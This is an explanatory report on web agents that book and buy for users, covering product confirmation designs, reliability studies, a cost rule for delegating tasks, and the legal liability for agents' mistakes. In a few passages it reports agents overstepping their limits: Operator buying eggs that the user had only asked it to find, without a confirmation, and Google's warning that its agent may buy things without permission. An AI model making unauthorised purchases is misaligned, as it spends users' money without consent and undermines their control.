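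The traveller can check bookings faster by using records that the agent does not write. Fowler learned of his purchase from his card's app, not from Operator. If the hotel's confirmation and a card alert cut the check from 6 minutes to 1, the average time the traveller spends on a booking falls from 12 minutes to 7. But no alert arrives for an email that the agent never sent, so the traveller still has to look for Ana's message in the sent folder.

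## What deployment requires of agents, companies and users

The companies that sell web agents largely decide who can stop a mistake, such as booking a hotel room for the wrong night, and who pays for it. They choose which steps need the user's approval and which the agent refuses, and they write terms of service that leave most of the losses with the user.

### How current products divide the work

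Going by their makers' help pages, three leading products would handle the Lyon request roughly like this:

| Stage | ChatGPT's cloud browser | Gemini's auto browse | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Asks before visiting each new website | Shows a plan for approval | Starts without approval in its default mode |
| Booking and paying | Asks for confirmation | Asks for confirmation or hands over to the user | Refuses |
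| Emailing Ana | Asks for confirmation | Asks for confirmation | Software checks the action |

OpenAI designed the cloud browser to request confirmation before any action that is hard to reverse or that commits the user financially or legally. Users set permission to visit websites separately. They can let ChatGPT approve addresses that seem safe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Neither setting removes the confirmation before a payment.

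Google separates steps that the user should perform from steps that the user should approve. Auto browse may hand the browser to the user to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. It "aims to" ask for confirmation before it sends messages, changes data, submits forms or schedules events, but Google also warns that the agent may buy something without permission.

Claude in Chrome has three modes, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. In manual mode, the user approves each action, or a plan in the older version of the side panel. In automatic mode, the default in the newer panel, software reviews every action and blocks those that look unsafe. In the third mode, neither the user nor software checks the actions. No mode lets Claude make purchases, create accounts, handle card details or permanently delete anything. Claude could therefore give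 the traveller a shortlist of hotels, but the traveller would have to book the room.

These limits can change within months. When OpenAI launched the cloud browser, it could neither sign in to websites nor pay, so tasks that needed either one stopped. It can now sign in, and it asks for confirmation before payments. At launch, OpenAI also warned that the final screenshot could be blank after a completed task, and told users to check the result before retrying. Retrying a completed hotel booking, for example, could book a second room.

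Companies differ on how closely the user should watch. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI withdrew, had a "watch mode" that required supervision on certain websites. The cloud browser works unattended and pauses only if it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. Google still wants users to be "extra watchful" when the agent handles an important task, is signed in to a site with sensitive information, or does anything where a mistake could be a problem, which includes almost every purchase. Microsoft's *Copilot Web Actions* describes a 2025 preview that offered a replay of each step after the task ended. A replay takes less time than watching live, but the user sees it only after the agent has paid.

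### Instructions to the user

OpenAI tells users to describe the outcome they want and to include the website, relevant details and any constraints. For its earlier agent, it advised against prompts like "Check my email and handle everything". Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* asks for specific, carefully tailored prompts and also recommends starting with research or form-filling instead of complex workflows with many steps. The Lyon request, which has six parts, is the kind of task Anthropic advises against starting with.

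The advice to be specific is sound, but users do not always know what they have left out. For example, a traveller who has forgotten that their employer requires booking through the company portal cannot include that rule in the prompt. Agents can recover some missing details by asking clarifying questions, but they rarely ask about a prohibition that nobody has mentioned.

OpenAI's launch page gave users a more practical list of things to check before confirming: the website, the recipient, the item and date, the price, and the action that ChatGPT proposed. A user who follows it would catch a wrong night, a wrong price or an email to the wrong Ana, but not an omission, because an agent that skips the email to Ana never asks for permission to send it.

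### Whether people read confirmations

All this leaves the user to state the limits, choose a mode, judge each confirmation and check the result. Much of the protection depends on whether people read what they approve.

Browser security warnings are a well-studied comparison. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. When the browser could not verify a secure connection, people continued past about a third of Firefox's warnings and 70% of Chrome's. Some of them surely read the warning and knew the site was harmless, so these figures do not measure how many people read the warnings. But the large difference between the browsers suggests that a warning's design and how often it reappears can affect how people respond.

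Users may find a web agent's confirmation requests easier to ignore than browser warnings because the requests are usually correct. Suppose an agent makes one wrong booking in 20, asks for approval three times per booking, and shows the error in only one of those three requests. The user then sees 59 correct requests for every wrong one. After a few weeks, approving without reading will seem safe. Programmers who use Claude Code similarly rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience.

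Confirmations can also confuse beginners. Some participants who tried Operator thought its "Take Over" message meant they had to do the whole task themselves. A confirmation helps only if the agent shows it, and Operator bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler without showing one.

### Reliability that rises with autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues end their study of agent reliability with four recommendations:

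1. Testers should run the same task several times and under varied conditions, then repeat the tests at intervals, because websites and databases keep changing after an agent's first test.
2. Developers should design and train agents for reliability as well as capability, especially where it has improved little, as with consistency.
3. Companies should use reliability scores when deciding on deployment. A company could require a minimum consistency before an agent moves from a pilot to real customers, and analyse every incident, as airlines do.
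4. The more autonomously an agent acts, the more reliable it should have to be.

The last recommendation matters most for web agents. A programmer reviews a coding assistant's suggestion before it takes effect, so a bad suggestion is merely annoying, but when a customer-service agent issues a refund, nobody reviews it first. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

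The argument for a lower standard when a person confirms an agent's actions depends on that person catching errors. A traveller who approves a booking without reading it is effectively using an autonomous agent, so a company cannot justify a lower standard just by adding a confirmation button. It would need to know how many errors its users catch at that step.

The recommendation also doesn't specify how reliable agents must be. Aviation, one of the models for the study, aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which is far stricter than hotel bookings need. The study's safety score reflects both how often an agent breaks a rule and how bad the violation is, but a severe violation, weighted 1, counts only four times as much as a mild one, weighted 0.25. On the web, a lost hotel room can easily cost 30 times as much as a failed search.

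### When to delegate without supervision

A simple rule lets users put in their own costs. Let S be the value of the time that the agent saves when it succeeds, f the chance that it fails, and L how much worse off a failure leaves the user than a success would. Delegating without supervision is worthwhile only if

S > f × L

or, put differently, if f is below S/L. The following figures are invented and value the traveller's time at 20 euros an hour:

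| Task | Time saved (S) | Cost of a failure (L) | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare five hotels | 9 minutes, or €3 | 15 minutes of extra work, or €5 | 60% |
| Book a refundable room, every error noticed in time | 18 minutes, or €6 | 24 minutes to cancel and rebook, or €8 | 75% |
| Book a refundable room, half of the errors noticed in time | €6 | Average of €8 and €150, or €79 | 7.6% |
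| Book a non-refundable room | €6 | €140 for the room and €10 of trouble, or €150 | 4% |

An agent that fails one time in ten is well worth using for the comparison, but not for booking the non-refundable room, where it saves 6 euros and loses an average of 15. If cancellation is free, the agent can be much less reliable, provided the traveller reads the booking email.

Now suppose the traveller reads a confirmation before the agent pays. Reading it takes a minute, worth €0.33, and a traveller who catches an error books by hand, which takes 20 minutes, worth €6.67. If the agent still fails one time in ten, delegating the non-refundable booking is worthwhile only if the traveller catches at least 65% of the errors. Someone who catches 80% gains about €2 per booking, and someone who catches half loses about €2.

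The kind of failure can matter more than the success rate. If one agent openly gives up on 20% of bookings and gets another 2% wrong, while a second never gives up but gets 5% wrong, the first fails more than four times as often. But its failures cost an average of €4.33 per booking (0.20 × 6.67 + 0.02 × 150), against €7.50 for the second, so it is the only one a traveller should use unsupervised for the non-refundable room. A success rate does not distinguish the two kinds of failure, so buyers should ask vendors how often an agent gives up and how often it gets a task wrong.

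The rule uses averages, so a traveller who would have to spend the night at the station should accept less risk than it allows. It also leaves out the trouble caused to Ana.

### Four ways to close the gap

Waiting for better models takes no effort from users and has worked before. On the hard tasks of Online-Mind2Web, the best agent in the original 2025 test completed about 43%, and GPT-5.4 later completed 77%, though different judges scored the two results. But two years of better models brought only small gains in Rabanser and colleagues' reliability score. People also give better agents harder tasks. Someone who stops dividing requests into parts because the agent has improved may see as many failures as before.

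A developer can instead train and test for reliability directly. In experiments, agents trained to recover from network faults, ask about missing details or work across several services improved at those skills. But Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can game their metrics, raising the scores without fixing the underlying faults. Training an agent to be consistent may also make it less likely to look for other ways to complete a task, which it needs to do when a website changes.

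Testing also takes more trials when failures must be rarer. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails on fewer than 4% of bookings, a tester needs 74 successes in a row, because 0.96⁷⁴ is just under 5%. To show that it fails on fewer than one in a thousand, the tester needs 2,995 in a row. These figures apply only if the test bookings resemble those of real users, and a new model or harness requires a new test.

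Keeping people in charge of the final step works with today's agents. A person who reads the date and the price can stop an error that neither the agent nor its developer foresaw, and coding assistants became popular on this basis despite their faults. But it also takes away part of what the user is paying for. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, Futurism argued that the need for approval left it "both too dumb and too powerful to just let loose", and recalled complaints that Operator asked its users for help too often. Fewer, better-timed requests would help. One request that shows the night, the total price, the cancellation terms and the card would protect the traveller better than five requests to click "Next".

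Structured interfaces let an agent use a website without clicking through its pages. With WebMCP, a proposed web standard, a website offers the agent tools, such as one that updates a shopping cart. The agent supplies the values that the tool requires, and the site carries out the action. In ChatGPT's desktop app, an arrow in the address bar shows which tools the page provides and whether they can change anything. Google supports the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents that it developed with companies including Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and Target, according to Google's *The new era of browsing*. OpenAI advises people to use a connected app rather than the cloud browser when an app can do the task.

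An agent that uses a tool with a date field avoids the calendars, double clicks and half-loaded buttons that caused agents to fail in earlier experiments. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that structure may also be why reliability improved more on τ-bench than on GAIA, but they do not rule out other reasons, such as task difficulty.

Structured tools do not help when the agent misunderstands a request. If it has misread the arrival time, a booking tool will still accept the wrong night. The AllSpark team's trained agent worked entirely through tools and still left two-thirds of its business tasks incomplete. OpenAI notes that many sites offer no tools, and that a tool works only on the page that provides it, so the agent would still have to carry the date from the rail site to the hotel site. OpenAI also warns that tools can expose functions the page lacks, which creates new openings for data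 theft and malicious instructions.

Combining structured interfaces with confirmations seems the most promising option for purchases. Once the price is a number in a named field, ordinary software can reject anything above 150 euros, regardless of how the model interpreted the request. It can also show the traveller the exact values that the hotel will receive. These checks would not have prevented a wrong arrival time or a forgotten email, but they would enforce the limits that users care about most.

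### What the law already settles

A traveller is normally bound by a booking that their software makes. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form a contract. In their official comments, the drafters treat the program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. They also foresaw that artificial intelligence might make such programs autonomous, and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

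Under Section 10, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can cancel the effect of the error if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. A typical case is a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a site with no review page. The shopper must notify the seller promptly, return or destroy the goods as instructed, and must not have benefited from them. A seller cannot remove this right by contract. Where the right does not apply, the ordinary law of mistake does, but it rarely helps a buyer if the seller had no reason to notice the error.

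European shoppers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive makes an exception for hotel rooms booked for specific dates, so a traveller whose agent chose a non-refundable room in Lyon could not rely on that right.

Companies are responsible for the agents they provide to customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, but another page on its website contradicted this. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument, found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. This small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but it applies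 the established principle that companies are responsible for what their websites tell customers.

Britain's consumer authority, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), took the same position in March 2026. Under its guidance, a business is responsible for what its AI agent does even if another company designed or supplied the agent, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), covers agents that answer queries, process refunds, recommend products or manage marketing. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* lists the CMA's main expectations as clear disclosure, proper training and testing, continuous monitoring and quick correction of problems. Although the guidance is not legally binding, the consumer law behind it is, and the CMA can fine companies up to 10% of their annual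 global turnover, according to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026).

If the Lyon hotel were in Britain and its own agent wrongly refused a refund, the hotel would be responsible. The guidance does not cover a traveller's own agent.

### What lawyers can still argue about

It is unclear whether section 10 protects someone whose own agent made the mistake. A traveller could argue that the agent is a tool, so its mistake is legally the traveller's own, like a typing error. The hotel could reply that the section protects an individual who deals with a machine, whereas here two machines dealt with each other. The hotel could also argue that its review page gave the traveller an opportunity to correct the booking. The drafters had little reason in 1999 to consider whether such a page provides that opportunity if only software reads it.

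Card rules raise a similar problem. US federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Fowler had signed in to the shops himself, and if he kept the eggs, he benefited from the purchase. But he had asked Operator only to find eggs. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, argues that nobody has clearly divided liability for unwanted purchases between the AI company, the payment network and the card issuer. The traveller's best course is to report the error to the hotel and the card issuer at once, because delay weakens almost any claim.

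A third dispute is whether the company that built the agent is responsible for its mistakes. *Moffatt* and the CMA's guidance make a business responsible to its customers for the agents it uses to deal with them. One could extend this to OpenAI or Google, since their subscribers are also customers, and an agent that buys something without the promised confirmation is arguably a defective service. The companies would answer that the subscriber chose the task, granted the access and accepted the risk under the terms of service.

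### What the providers' terms disclaim

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users are responsible for the actions and transactions of its Dots and related agentic features. They must also give clear instructions, set limits, provide oversight suited to the consequences, monitor their accounts and promptly report payment errors to the bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas dates these clauses to September 30, 2026. Google makes users of auto browse responsible for "mistakes and unexpected results like purchases".

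Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for all of Claude's actions, warn that these may not "operate as you intended", and tell users not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. Anthropic's permissions guide prohibits Claude in Chrome from making purchases, but the company's safety page lists purchases among the actions users are responsible for, so users would be responsible for any purchase it made despite the prohibition.

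Anthropic limits its total liability to the past six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. OpenAI's limit is twelve months' fees or $100, as quoted by ConductAtlas. A subscriber who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120 from Anthropic and $240 from OpenAI, however large the loss. Anthropic's users also agree to cover the company's losses from claims that arise out of their use of Claude's actions, so a user could in principle owe more than the price of the room after a dispute with a hotel.

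Shops also protect themselves. In its terms, quoted by ConductAtlas, Instacart warns customers that they connect outside automated systems at their own risk and that such tools may not do what the customer intends. If an agent orders the wrong groceries, the customer may find that both the agent's maker and the shop have disclaimed responsibility.

Anthropic's terms limit its liability only as far as local law permits, and they acknowledge that some jurisdictions do not allow such limits. In Britain and the EU, courts can refuse to enforce unfair terms against consumers. If an agent skipped its own confirmation step and made a purchase, a court could find it unfair to charge the user, but it could also decide that the user had accepted a known risk.

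The project Loyal Agents examined the consumer terms of four AI products and found that all of them left the risk with the user, even with a paid subscription. It proposes that providers voluntarily accept defined duties, including loyalty, care and confirmation. The economic case for this is fairly strong. A provider is better placed to prevent failures because it can see them across millions of tasks and change the harness, whereas a user sees one failure and can change only the next prompt. If 2% of bookings went wrong at a cost of 150 euros each, full compensation would average 3 euros per booking. A provider that paid this compensation could add the 3 euros to its price and would have a direct reason to reduce the failure rate.

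Full compensation would also reward users for careless requests, and providers would find it hard to tell an agent's mistake from a traveller's change of mind. Requiring providers to pay only when the agent skipped a required confirmation or broke a limit the user had stated would avoid most of these problems, because providers can check both in their own logs. Fowler would have got his $31.43 back, but a traveller who forgot to mention the number of nights would still pay for the agent's wrong guess.
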